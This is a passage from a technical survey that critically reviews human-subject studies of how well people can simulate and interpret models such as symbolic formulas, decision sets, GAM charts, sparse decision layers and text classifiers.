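The formula in the first sample question has two variables, three constants and five operations, so its length is 10. One of the operations, the cosine, is non-arithmetic, and it forms a chain of length one. The predicted score is

$$79.1-2.0-2.5-3.4-4.5=66.7$$

The coefficients imply that the type of operation matters more than the formula's length. Multiplying part of a formula by another constant adds two to its length and one to its operation count, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Applying a cosine lowers the score by 4.1 points. If the cosine extends the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations, the score falls by 8.6 points, which is about as much as nine or ten multiplications would lower it.

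The fitted formula gives the two-feature model of apartment prices a score of 75.3 and the eight-feature model 64.5, slightly below the short formula with one cosine. But the eight-feature model has 33 symbols, more than any formula in the survey could have, and for much larger models the predicted scores are impossible. A linear model with 1,000 features would score about −1,721, when the lowest possible score is zero.

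Even within its range, the fit explains only about half of the variance in the scores, with an average error of 26 percent. The separate coefficients for length and number of operations mean little, because adding operations almost always makes a formula longer. The scores don't measure simulatability alone, since they combine answers about outputs with answers about properties and weight both by confidence. A formula whose output people calculate correctly but with little confidence would get a low score. Most respondents were connected with universities or interested in mathematics, and a less mathematical group might find a cosine even harder.

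Virgolin's team used the fitted formula to guide searches for models on 13 datasets, and compared the results with those of searches that minimized length. The guided searches tended to find longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations. The most accurate of these formulas fitted the training data significantly better on all but one dataset. The researchers thought the formulas were also arguably easier to interpret, but did not test people on them.

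Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, in which 61 engineering students repeatedly chose the more interpretable of two formulas while a search was running. A neural network learned each student's preferences and used them to steer the search. Afterwards, students compared the resulting formulas with similarly accurate ones from searches that used either the 2020 formula or length alone. They had no clear preference among the simpler formulas. Among more complex ones, they moderately preferred those from their own searches to those based on the 2020 formula. On one of the two datasets, though, they slightly preferred the formulas found by minimizing length.

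Virgolin and colleagues also found that the students' rankings of formulas were, on average, closer to one another than to the ranking by the 2020 formula or by length. Some of that agreement may come from the method, because every student's network first learned from the 2020 formula. The follow-up is evidence about which formulas people find interpretable at a glance. It doesn't test whether the fitted coefficients predict how well people can simulate a formula, because the students never worked out an output.

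### Arithmetic or understanding

People can complete a worksheet without understanding the model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may have simulated networks about as well as logistic regressions because the two worksheets were so similar. If so, the scores reflect how well people follow worksheets as much as how simulatable the models are.

Even a correct answer doesn't show whether a participant understood the model. The logistic formula gives more than 0.5 exactly when the total is positive, so a participant who knew this could have answered from the sign of the total. The worksheet instructed all participants to use the search bar for this last step, and the answer is the same whether someone saw the shortcut or typed in the formula.

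The "what if" task was meant to require more than arithmetic, and on the sample network participants could use insight to answer it quickly. The changed input has $a=-89$ instead of −85. All three neurons in the second layer had passed on zero. The change raises the first neuron's value by about 10, but its weights in the second layer are either zero or negative, so those neurons still pass on zero and the answer is still no. A participant who saw this could reply in seconds. Without seeing it, they would have to repeat most of the worksheet or guess. With trees, a participant could answer correctly by following another path, which took no more insight than the first time. High scores on the "what if" task therefore don't show that people understood the trees better than the networks.

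The property questions in the 2020 survey come closer to testing understanding, because calculating one output cannot establish that a function is bounded or always defined. Those properties concern all the inputs in a range. But Virgolin's team averaged these answers with the answers about outputs, so their fitted formula cannot show whether the people who could calculate outputs also understood the functions.

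The defence attorney only needs to do the arithmetic, and she can complete a second worksheet to find out whether her client would have received a different score at another age. Slack and colleagues did not give participants a second worksheet. If they had, people would probably have done about as well on the changed input as on the original, since the task would have been the same. The low "what if" scores for networks show how hard it is to foresee the effect of a change without redoing the calculation. This is a problem mainly for people who have to consider many possible changes and don't have time to fill in a worksheet for each.

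## Rules and charts: which kind of size costs readers effort

An operation count measures a model's size by the number of steps in its calculation, but equally long calculations can differ in how much a person has to keep in mind. Two groups of researchers tried to measure this mental load instead. A group at Harvard and Google timed people as they worked through written rules, and a group in Singapore counted the bars and trends in charts of a model.

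Both groups drew on the idea of cognitive chunks. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven chunks in working memory, but that each chunk can be large. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine chunks for someone who sees only letters, but three for someone who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA.

### Rules about alien meals

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested people on decision sets, which are unordered lists of if-then rules, to learn which kinds of size matter most to the reader. A decision set can grow by adding rules, lengthening them, defining new concepts or repeating the same condition in several rules. A developer can penalize any of these during training, but each penalty may make the model less accurate.

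They wrote the decision sets by hand, and made them about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one version the rules gave each alien's food preferences, and in the other its medicines. The logic was the same in both. A small example appears in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a technical report on the same experiments. With brackets to show how the conditions group, it reads:

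- calm, or (nodding and sunny) → spices, or (vegetables and grains)
- (rainy and grumpy), or calm → dairy, or vegetables

Suppose it is sunny and the alien is nodding and grumpy. The first rule applies because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because the alien isn't calm and it isn't raining. The alien will accept spices, or vegetables together with grains. In the simulation task, participants ticked boxes to choose a meal, and any choice that the rules allowed was correct. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each group, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains.

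There were two other tasks. In the verification task, participants saw a recommended meal and judged whether it fitted the rules. For example, bagels alone would not fit, because this alien wants vegetables with its grains. In the "what if" task, participants also saw a change to one observation and judged whether it would change the verdict on the meal. If it were rainy instead of sunny, the second rule would apply instead of the first, so a meal of spices would no longer be acceptable.

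### Seconds per rule, concept and repetition

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each version. The first used 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. The second used decision sets with 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. The third varied how often the observed conditions appeared in the rules, from two to five times. For every question, they recorded how long the participant took, whether the participant answered correctly, and how hard the participant found the question on a five-point scale.

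The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic.

The experiments extended an earlier study by the same group. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, had used similar decision sets but only the verification task. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly:

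| Change to the decision set | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the observed conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

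In the 2019 experiments, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of new concepts was significant in both versions, and that of repetition in neither. The number and length of the rules had significant effects only in the medicine version. (The text of both 2019 papers names the meal version here, but their tables show the opposite.)

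Repetition matters to developers because some training methods are designed to avoid it. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec published one such method, which learns decision sets and penalizes overlap between rules, among other things. Lage and colleagues suggest that developers pay more attention to length and to how they introduce new concepts.

The earlier study gives weaker evidence that concepts slow readers more than rules do. In that study, eight more rules added between 26 and 30 seconds, and four more concepts added between 18 and 34. Repetition also had a significant effect in the meal version. In both studies, a new concept added more time than a repetition, but the time added by a rule differed between them.

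Comparing concepts with rules is also not quite fair. According to the technical report, participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, so they couldn't skim for the relevant one. Extra rules often didn't apply, and a reader can rule those out at a glance. The difference resembles Lipton's distinction between the size of the whole model and the work of one prediction. An extra rule adds mostly to the model's size, while a concept that the reader has to use adds to both. Ten concepts in a decision set might add very little effort if each input involved only one of them.

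The researchers also wrote only one decision set for each combination of sizes and changed the words between tasks, so an awkwardly written set could have affected the estimates for its whole condition.

### Naming a concept made people slower

The researchers presented each new concept either explicitly or implicitly. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, an alien is "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. The explicit version defines "windy" on its own line and uses only that word in later rules. The implicit version omits the word and repeats "checking the news or coughing" in each rule that involves the concept.

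Both groups of researchers expected the explicit presentation to be faster, because it shortens the rules and lets people remember one word instead of a longer condition. It was slower in all four experiments, by 12 to 15 seconds in 2018 and 8 to 13 seconds in 2019. People also tended to rate it as harder to use.

One explanation is that the reader has to find two lines instead of one, the definition and the rule that uses it. Lage and colleagues also wonder whether the result depends on how familiar the concept is. Their participants had little chance to become familiar with any concept, because every question was about a different alien and each named concept appeared only twice in the rules. CIA is a single item only for people who already know the abbreviation. A doctor who reads "hypertension" in a rule doesn't need to look up the definition, and would probably find the rule harder to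 read with the blood pressure thresholds written out. The experiments show that a newly defined word slows readers at first, but they didn't test whether it saves time later.

### Slower answers, not more wrong ones

In the 2019 study by Lage and colleagues, none of the changes to the decision sets had a significant effect on accuracy. They attribute this to their instructions, which told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Participants who found a decision set hard could follow those instructions by taking longer.

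The medicine version of the earlier study showed hints of effects on accuracy. People were significantly less accurate with more rules but more accurate with more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully.

In pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers asked for quick answers or set a time limit, because people preferred answering as time ran out to not answering. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for explanations. People did equally well at simulation with sparse explanations and with ones designed to match the model faithfully, but under time pressure they did best with the sparse ones. An experiment that measures only accuracy and sets no time limit could therefore miss most of the extra effort a larger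 model requires. That effort matters under Lipton's criterion because the criterion includes a time limit.

The type of task affected accuracy more than the size of the decision set did. In the experiments on rule size, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question when the rules were about medicines, and less than a fifth when they were about meals. At a quarter of the odds, someone who got 95 percent of the simulation questions right would get about 82 percent of the "what if" questions right. The "what if" questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer, though the rules stayed on the screen. Participants probably had to work through the rules twice, once for each input. Slack and colleagues found no such gap in accuracy with trees, but their second question asked only for the new output.

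People's difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times, and Lage and colleagues suggest that ratings might sometimes replace more expensive measurements. They caution that participants received a flat $3, so questions that took longer lowered their hourly pay, and participants may have disliked them for that reason.

### Counting the trends and bars in a chart

Nobody in these experiments had to remember the rules. Memory was central to *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020), which studied models that people read as charts and compared sparse linear models with GAMs.

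A sparse linear model fits in one bar chart, where the length of each bar shows a coefficient. A GAM can be more accurate, but it needs a separate line graph for each feature's curve, so a reader has many graphs to read. Abdul and colleagues designed a hybrid called COGAM (for Cognitive-GAM) that keeps curves for the features that benefit most from them, uses bars for others and drops the rest.

To choose between such models, they needed a measure that covers both curves and bars. Research on how people read graphs suggested one for the curves. Readers take in a line as a trend, and a reversal of the trend breaks it up. A curve that rises, falls and rises again therefore has three sections, one more than its number of turning points, and Abdul and colleagues count each section as a chunk. Their formula for the cognitive load of a display is

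$$\text{load} \propto N_{\text{curve}}+\alpha N_{\text{line}}+\beta N_{\text{bar}}$$

where $N_{\text{curve}}$ is the total number of sections in all the curves, $N_{\text{line}}$ is the number of graphs that show a straight line, and $N_{\text{bar}}$ is the number of bars. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow for the possibility that a straight line or a bar is easier or harder to take in than a section of a curve. A display with four bars and two curves, one with a single turning point and the other with three, has a load of $2+4+4\beta$.

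### Calibrating the formula against reading time

To estimate the weights, Abdul and colleagues asked people to study charts of a model that predicts house prices in Boston. They warned participants that the charts would disappear before the questions, and measured how long each person studied the charts. The 27 displays had 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves, straight lines and bars. Of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey, 305 passed a graph-reading test.

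With the terms for age, recall accuracy and the intercept left out, the fitted equation for reading time $t$ is

$$\log t = 0.039\,N_{\text{curve}}+0.071\,N_{\text{line}}+0.048\,N_{\text{bar}}$$

If the logarithm is natural, each section of a curve adds about 4 percent to the reading time, each straight-line graph about 7 percent and each bar about 5 percent. So people read a straight-line effect faster as a bar than as a graph, which is why the hybrid uses bars.

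Dividing each coefficient by 0.039 should give the weights in the load formula, about 1.8 for $\alpha$ and 1.2 for $\beta$. Abdul and colleagues report 1.83 and 0.686. Their figure for $\beta$ seems to come from dividing the coefficient for a bar by the one for a straight-line graph, so it makes bars look too easy compared with curves. The two curves in the example above have a load of 6, which is equivalent to nearly nine bars with the published weight but only about five with the weight implied by the reading times.

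The calibration is also poor evidence that turning points make a curve slower to read. In the original regression, each additional curve increased reading time, but adding sections without adding curves slightly reduced it. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of sections, about 3.4 on average, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects well and combined them into one coefficient. The data do support the claim that a typical curve takes about as long to read as three bars, but this is an average over very different readers, since the regression explains only about a third of the variation in reading time.

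### Bars were easier to remember, curves easier to use

In the main study, Abdul and colleagues compared a sparse linear model, a full GAM and one hybrid. They chose a hybrid that was about as accurate as the GAM and had about the same estimated load as the linear model, so the study tested their idea under favourable conditions. Of 1,858 people, only the 398 who passed the graph-reading test took part, and each saw one of the three displays.

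After studying the charts, participants reproduced them from memory by drawing the curves on empty axes and setting the length of the bars. The researchers turned each drawing back into a model and compared its outputs with those of the original. Then the charts reappeared, and participants answered "what if" questions about how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another. The results were:

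| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading time | The linear model and the hybrid took about equally long, and the GAM took longer (p = 0.0043) |
| Recall of the charts | The linear model and the hybrid were about equal, and the GAM was worse (p < 0.0001) |
| Error on "what if" questions | Largest with the linear model, smaller with the hybrid, smallest with the GAM (p < 0.0001) |

People matched about three out of four charts to the correct feature names in all three conditions, and they reported similar mental effort. The paper contradicts itself about which display was hardest to understand. It was the GAM according to the test the paper reports, but the linear model according to its summary.

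The arithmetic each chart requires may explain the "what if" result, which is surprising if a linear model is the simplest kind. To use a bar, a person has to read the coefficient and multiply it by the change in the feature. With a curve, the person reads two heights and subtracts one from the other. One participant complained that the bars left much of the maths to the reader, and another found the negative bars confusing.

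Participants only had to work out the change in price due to one feature, which in these models doesn't depend on the others. To calculate the full price, they would have had to multiply once per feature with bars or read one height per feature with curves, then add the results. Reading a height can be easier than multiplying, but it is less exact, and twelve small reading errors could add up. The study didn't test full simulation, so it doesn't show which model people would have simulated more accurately.

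### Can one curve replace several weights?

Abdul and colleagues suggest that a single curve can be easier to remember than several weights. A reader might remember from a curve that the price falls steeply with distance from the city and then levels off, whereas weights shown as bars are separate facts, each with its own label, sign and length. Earlier research had found that people tend to describe trends when they see a line graph and individual values when they see bars.

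A curve can also make other features unnecessary. If a feature's true effect is curved, a linear model can't fit it and may add other features to recover some of the lost accuracy. In tests without people, Abdul and colleagues found hybrids for one set of house prices that were about as accurate as the sparse linear model but had a lower estimated load. In the charts, a few curves had replaced a larger number of bars. On two of their four datasets, some hybrids were about as accurate as a GAM, with an estimated load no higher than a sparse linear model's.

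The user study gives this suggestion only limited support. People remembered the hybrid and linear models equally well, and they remembered the GAM, which had the most curves, worst. One participant said that some of its curves seemed little different from random noise. The study did not include a direct test, which would replace several bars with one smooth curve in an otherwise identical model.

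The study counts against the claim that sparse linear models are always the easiest to interpret. They were among the quickest to read and the easiest to remember, which should help someone keep the whole model in mind. But when people had the charts in front of them, they were better at working out the effect of a change with curves.

The Singapore group later tried another way of combining simplicity and accuracy. *Incremental XAI* gives readers one set of weights for typical cases and a few adjustments for special ones, so they don't have to learn separate weights for each case. People remembered these explanations better than ones that gave new weights for every input.

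### Kinks and rated effort

The 2020 calibration did not settle how much turning points matter. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues studied single curves with a much wider range of shapes in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024). They trained three kinds of GAM on 20 datasets, selected 144 of the resulting plots and removed the labels, so that only the shape could affect people's judgements. The 57 participants had all passed a test of reading line graphs. They rated the mental effort of reading the plots on a nine-point scale, and at least 12 people rated each plot.

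Kruschel and colleagues then compared five measures of a plot's shape. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse. Its relation to the ratings was not a straight line, because each further kink mattered less than the one before. The fitted formula for a plot with $k$ kinks is

$$\text{rated load}=1.724+1.377\ln(1+k)$$

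The first kink raises the predicted rating by almost a point, and the twelfth by only about a tenth. A plot with 4 kinks has a predicted rating of 3.94, one with 6 has 4.40, and one with 50 has 7.14.

This formula explains 86.4 percent of the variance in the average ratings. Without the logarithm, kinks explain 73.2 percent. Kruschel and colleagues argue that kinks are a better measure than the visual chunks used in earlier work, but with the same logarithm, chunks explain 85.7 percent. The two measures are also closely related, since $1+k$ is exactly the number of sections in the COGAM formula if every turning point counts. So the study supports counting sections, but suggests that a curve's load grows more slowly than the number of sections.

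Averaging the ratings removes most of the disagreement between people, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. When participants saw two plots and chose the one that required more effort, their choices matched the kink formula 75.4 percent of the time and contradicted it 15.6 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the two plots had the same number of kinks.

The study measured how much effort people thought the plots required, not whether they could simulate a GAM. To get one output from a curve, a person only has to read its height at one point, whether the curve has 4 kinks or 50. Kinks could still make that reading less accurate. In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues found that more participants misread values on plots with a higher predicted load. They did not test displays with several curves, which a person would need to simulate a whole model.

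### Rules and weights from memory

A rule can be easy to follow on the page and hard to remember. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared decision trees with linear weights. Their 340 participants predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, with labels that hid what the two classes meant. Each person saw a tree that approximated the network, a set of weights, or a mixture of the two, and made some predictions with the explanation in view and others from memory. The explanations matched the network's output in 90 percent of cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90 percent.

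People with trees predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wines while they could see the tree. From memory, they managed 63.9 percent for both mushrooms and wines. People with weights did about equally well with and without the explanation in view. They did better than people with trees when predicting wines from memory (72.3 percent), but much worse when predicting mushrooms with the explanation in view (65.6 percent).

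Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of their participants that offers a possible reason. It stores each weight of a linear model as one item in memory. For a tree, it stores four items at every branching point (the feature, the threshold and the two branches) and one at every endpoint (the label). A linear model with three weights therefore has three items, while a full tree of depth 2 has 16. Following one path through the tree uses seven of them.

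The model treats an item as easier to recall if the person has used it often and recently. It calculates the item's activation as

$$A=\ln\Big(\sum_j \Delta_j^{-0.5}\Big)-m+\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the time since the $j$th use, $m$ is the number of ways in which the item fails to match what the person is looking for, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Recall succeeds if $A$ is above a threshold. Ignoring noise and mismatches, an item that someone used 4 and 25 seconds ago has an activation of $\ln(0.5+0.2)$, or −0.36. With only the earlier use, it would be −1.61. This puts trees at a further disadvantage, because a reader uses a branching point only when an input's path goes through it, while every weight can be useful for every input.

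The computer model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' accuracy across 12 conditions. But Rawshan and colleagues had fitted the model to the same participants' answers, so the correlation is not an independent test of how memory works.

They also varied the size of the explanations, using three or six weights and trees of depth 2 or 3. Size had no significant effect, whereas going from two to eight visible coefficients made a large difference in the apartment experiments. The range of sizes was smaller here, and only about 28 people saw each combination of size, format and dataset, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

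Interviews with 24 students before the main study suggest another reason. Some students multiplied and added, but skipped features that contributed little and rounded the rest. Others ignored the size of the weights and looked only at their signs and at whether each feature was high or low. One student classifying mushrooms mainly used height and width. Adding three small weights changes very little for someone who reads the display this way.

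## Linear models with thousands of features: image and text classifiers

Unlike most of the models so far, a linear model with thousands of features is too large to fit on a screen, so experimenters can only show people an excerpt and ask them to predict the output from it. Two studies from 2021 did this and got apparently opposite results. In one, people predicted an image classifier's output well above chance once the researchers had made its final layer sparse. In the other, people who had seen coefficients of a linear text classifier predicted its output no better than people who hadn't.

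### The linear model at the end of a neural network

The image study comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They treat a deep network as two parts. The earlier layers turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, the deep features, each of which measures how strongly the image contains some pattern. The last layer, which they call the decision layer, is a linear model that computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$ from those features. The network then converts the scores into probabilities,

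$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_d e^{z_d}}$$

and outputs the class with the highest one.

Wong and colleagues' main image classifier was ResNet-50, a network with 2,048 deep features, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its decision layer has about two million weights. Even given all the feature values, a person taking ten seconds per arithmetic step would need more than 11 hours to calculate the score for one class. The researchers wanted a layer that developers could inspect for faults, so they kept the deep features and trained a sparse decision layer on them.

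They used the elastic net, which replaces the lasso's penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_j\Big(\alpha|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\beta_j^2\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that divides the penalty between absolute values and squares. For a single standardized feature whose ordinary regression coefficient is $b$, the solution is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b|-\lambda\alpha,\,0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

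The numerator is the lasso's rule, and the denominator shrinks the coefficients that the rule leaves nonzero. With $\lambda=10$ and $\alpha=0.9$, ordinary coefficients of 50, 12, 6 and −3 become 20.5, 1.5, 0 and 0.

The elastic net's squared penalty matters when features are correlated. Suppose two features are identical and their weights must total 10. The lasso's penalty is the same for weights of 10 and 0 as for 5 and 5, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The squares add up to 100 in the first case and 50 in the second, so the elastic net splits the weight evenly. Correlated features therefore tend to enter the model together, which makes the solution more stable but can give the reader more features to look at.

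Wong and colleagues fitted the layer for a series of values of $\lambda$, starting with one so large that every coefficient was zero. They then took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5 percent of the best. They report that about 20 features per class are enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. A person given the values of those features could calculate a class's score in under seven minutes. The sparse layer they chose for the standard ResNet-50 reduced accuracy only from 74.03 to 72.24 percent.

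Later methods use even fewer weights. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24 percent of the weights, which would be about five per class in a layer with 2,048 features.

### Five patterns and three photographs

Wong and colleagues tested whether sparsity helps people with a simulation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to mislead the network. Networks trained this way tend to have features that people recognize more easily. The sparse layer used an average of 39 features per class, more than the 20-feature version, and classified 57.65 percent of test images correctly.

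Participants saw five of the features that the layer used for one class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image optimized to activate it as strongly as possible, with its weight underneath on a scale from 0 to 100. Without being told the class, participants then chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The correct answer was the photograph that the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class, even if it showed something else.

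The researchers made ten such tasks for each of 100 classes in each of the two layers, 2,000 in all. They gave every task to five people, at four cents each, and combined the answers by majority vote, giving more weight to confident answers. Random guessing would be right 33.33 percent of the time.

| Tasks | Dense layer, correct | Sparse layer, correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Correct photograph shows the class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
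| Correct photograph shows something else | 30.64% | 57.33% |

The overall accuracies have margins of error of about three percentage points, so pure guessing could explain the dense layer's result but not the sparse layer's. These accuracies are for the combined vote, so a typical participant working alone may have done worse.

Participants could sometimes have succeeded through prior knowledge, although Wong and colleagues say they could not have, because they did not know the class. For the class "quill", the sparse layer's features seemed to respond to feathery textures and to a glass bottle in the background. Someone who guesses from these that the class is a quill can look for a quill and ignore the features. This might be one reason why people did better when the correct photograph showed the class. But judging by the percentages, the correct photograph showed something else in more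 than 60 percent of the tasks, and people who had the sparse layer's features still chose it far more often than chance, so they must have learned something about the model beyond the name of the class.

The photographs were also far apart when ranked by the probability the network gave to the class. The correct one came from the top 0.01 percent of test images, and the other two came from the 98th to 99th and the 90th to 95th percentiles. Telling an extreme case from two milder ones is much easier than predicting which of 1,000 classes the network will output for a photograph.

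### How much of each layer the participants saw

Five features are about an eighth of the number the sparse layer uses on average for a class, but only a quarter of one percent of the number the dense layer uses. Wong and colleagues' accuracy tests suggest how much this matters. For each layer, they measured the classifier's accuracy with only the features that had the largest weights (ten for images and five for text), and then with only the others. The table includes Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, and a classifier that judges whether sentences from film reviews are favourable.

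| Classifier | Dense: all | Dense: largest only | Dense: the others | Sparse: all | Sparse: largest only | Sparse: the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
| Places-10, standard | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
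| Film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

The contrast is clearest for the film reviews, where five features give the sparse layer all of its accuracy but leave the dense layer barely above chance. For adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the kind used in the human test, the ten largest features keep about three quarters of the sparse layer's accuracy and less than half of the dense layer's. A person who perfectly understood those ten dense features would still be missing most of what the layer uses.

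The pattern has exceptions. On Places-10, the standard network's dense layer does as well with ten features as with all of them, and nearly as well without those ten, so the same information must be present many times over. These tests are also only indirect evidence about simulation, because they measure how often the reduced layer predicts the true class. A reduced layer could be as accurate as the full one and still disagree with it on many images.

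The human test probably put the dense layer at a further disadvantage. The researchers showed participants five features drawn at random from those whose weight was more than 5 percent of the largest weight, rather than the five with the largest weights. In a dense layer, hundreds of features may pass that threshold, so a random five will usually include few important ones. Participants might have done better with the dense layer's top five.

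So the gap between 63 and 36 percent is good evidence that five features are more informative about a sparse layer than about a dense one. It is much weaker evidence that people can simulate the sparse layer. The participants did not see most of its features or do any sums. Even an exact score for the target class would not have determined the ranking, because each probability also depends on the scores of the other 999 classes.

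### Who computes the features

Participants in Wong and colleagues' experiment judged by eye whether a photograph contained a pattern, rather than simulating the network that produces the deep features. Human perception therefore replaced nearly all of the network's computation. A person can easily work out a short weighted sum only if they already have the correct feature values.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how well people supply those numbers. Their explanations approximated an image classifier with a weighted sum of named concepts. For instance, the score for "bedroom" might rise by 4.2 if the photograph contains a bed and fall by 1.5 if it contains a coffee table. Participants ticked the concepts they saw, and the computer did the arithmetic for four possible classes. There were 125 participants, some of whom saw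 example photographs instead of concepts. The results for the concept groups were:

| Concepts | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts that people recognized | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

The prediction in the last column is the class that scored highest when the computer used the concepts people had ticked. Guessing would have given 25 percent accuracy, and people who saw only example photographs reached 60.0 percent. With four times as many concepts, people took more than twice as long and missed more of them, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is that the extra concepts had small weights. Missing a bed lowers the bedroom score by 4.2 points, but missing a clock lowers it by only 0.3. With about 30 people in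 each group and large differences between them, the study could also have failed to detect a drop in accuracy of several percentage points.

The researchers used only photographs for which the weighted sum, given the correct concepts, agreed with the classifier. People's mistakes in recognizing concepts were therefore enough to lower accuracy to about 64 percent.

The classifier itself can get the concepts wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied networks that first score an image for named concepts and then classify it with a linear layer. Some reached high accuracy with few concepts, but many of those concepts were not in the picture. Someone who checks the picture for the named concepts will then put different numbers into the sum than the network did, however short the sum is. They propose a measure that combines sparsity, accuracy and the share of active concepts that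 are present in the image, and report that it tracks people's trust more closely than standard measures do. But trust may be a poor guide to how well people can simulate a model. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them answer "what if" questions.

### Editing hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn to predict whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. Using text avoids the problem of recognizing features, because anyone can see which words a review contains.

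The reviews came mainly from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers took genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and paid people a dollar each to write fake ones. Three students who tried to tell the genuine reviews from the fake ones were right 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 percent of the time.

One of Arora and colleagues' two classifiers was a logistic regression on a bag of words, so it ignored word order and had one feature for each word in its vocabulary. It was right 87.8 percent of the time. The other was BERT, a neural network for text, and it was right 89.8 percent of the time.

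The 173 participants, in seven groups of about 25, each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's label. They then saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and had three minutes to lower that confidence by editing the review without changing what it said about the stay. The screen updated the prediction after every edit. In the training phase, most groups also saw highlights marking the important words, while two control groups never did. Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each label they flipped.

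Hase and Bansal's participants had reported trouble remembering what they learned in training, so Arora and colleagues put a test review after every two training reviews. Their participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's response to about 225 texts, far more than in earlier simulation tests.

For the linear model, the highlights showed the coefficients. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients, a method that tracks how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text. Two other groups saw the coefficients of a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. Its predictions matched BERT's on 88.2 percent of a separate set of reviews. One of these two groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

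| Classifier and explanation | Simulation correct | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, coefficients | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, coefficients of the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
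| BERT, the same with word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved simulation. The estimated benefit of seeing the linear model's coefficients was 2.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.1 to 6.7), so a benefit as large as the 27-point gap in the image study is very unlikely.

Participants may not have been simulating the linear model. If someone judges reviews correctly 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will match an 87.8 percent accurate model about 58 percent of the time just by giving their own opinion. Both groups matched the model slightly less often than that.

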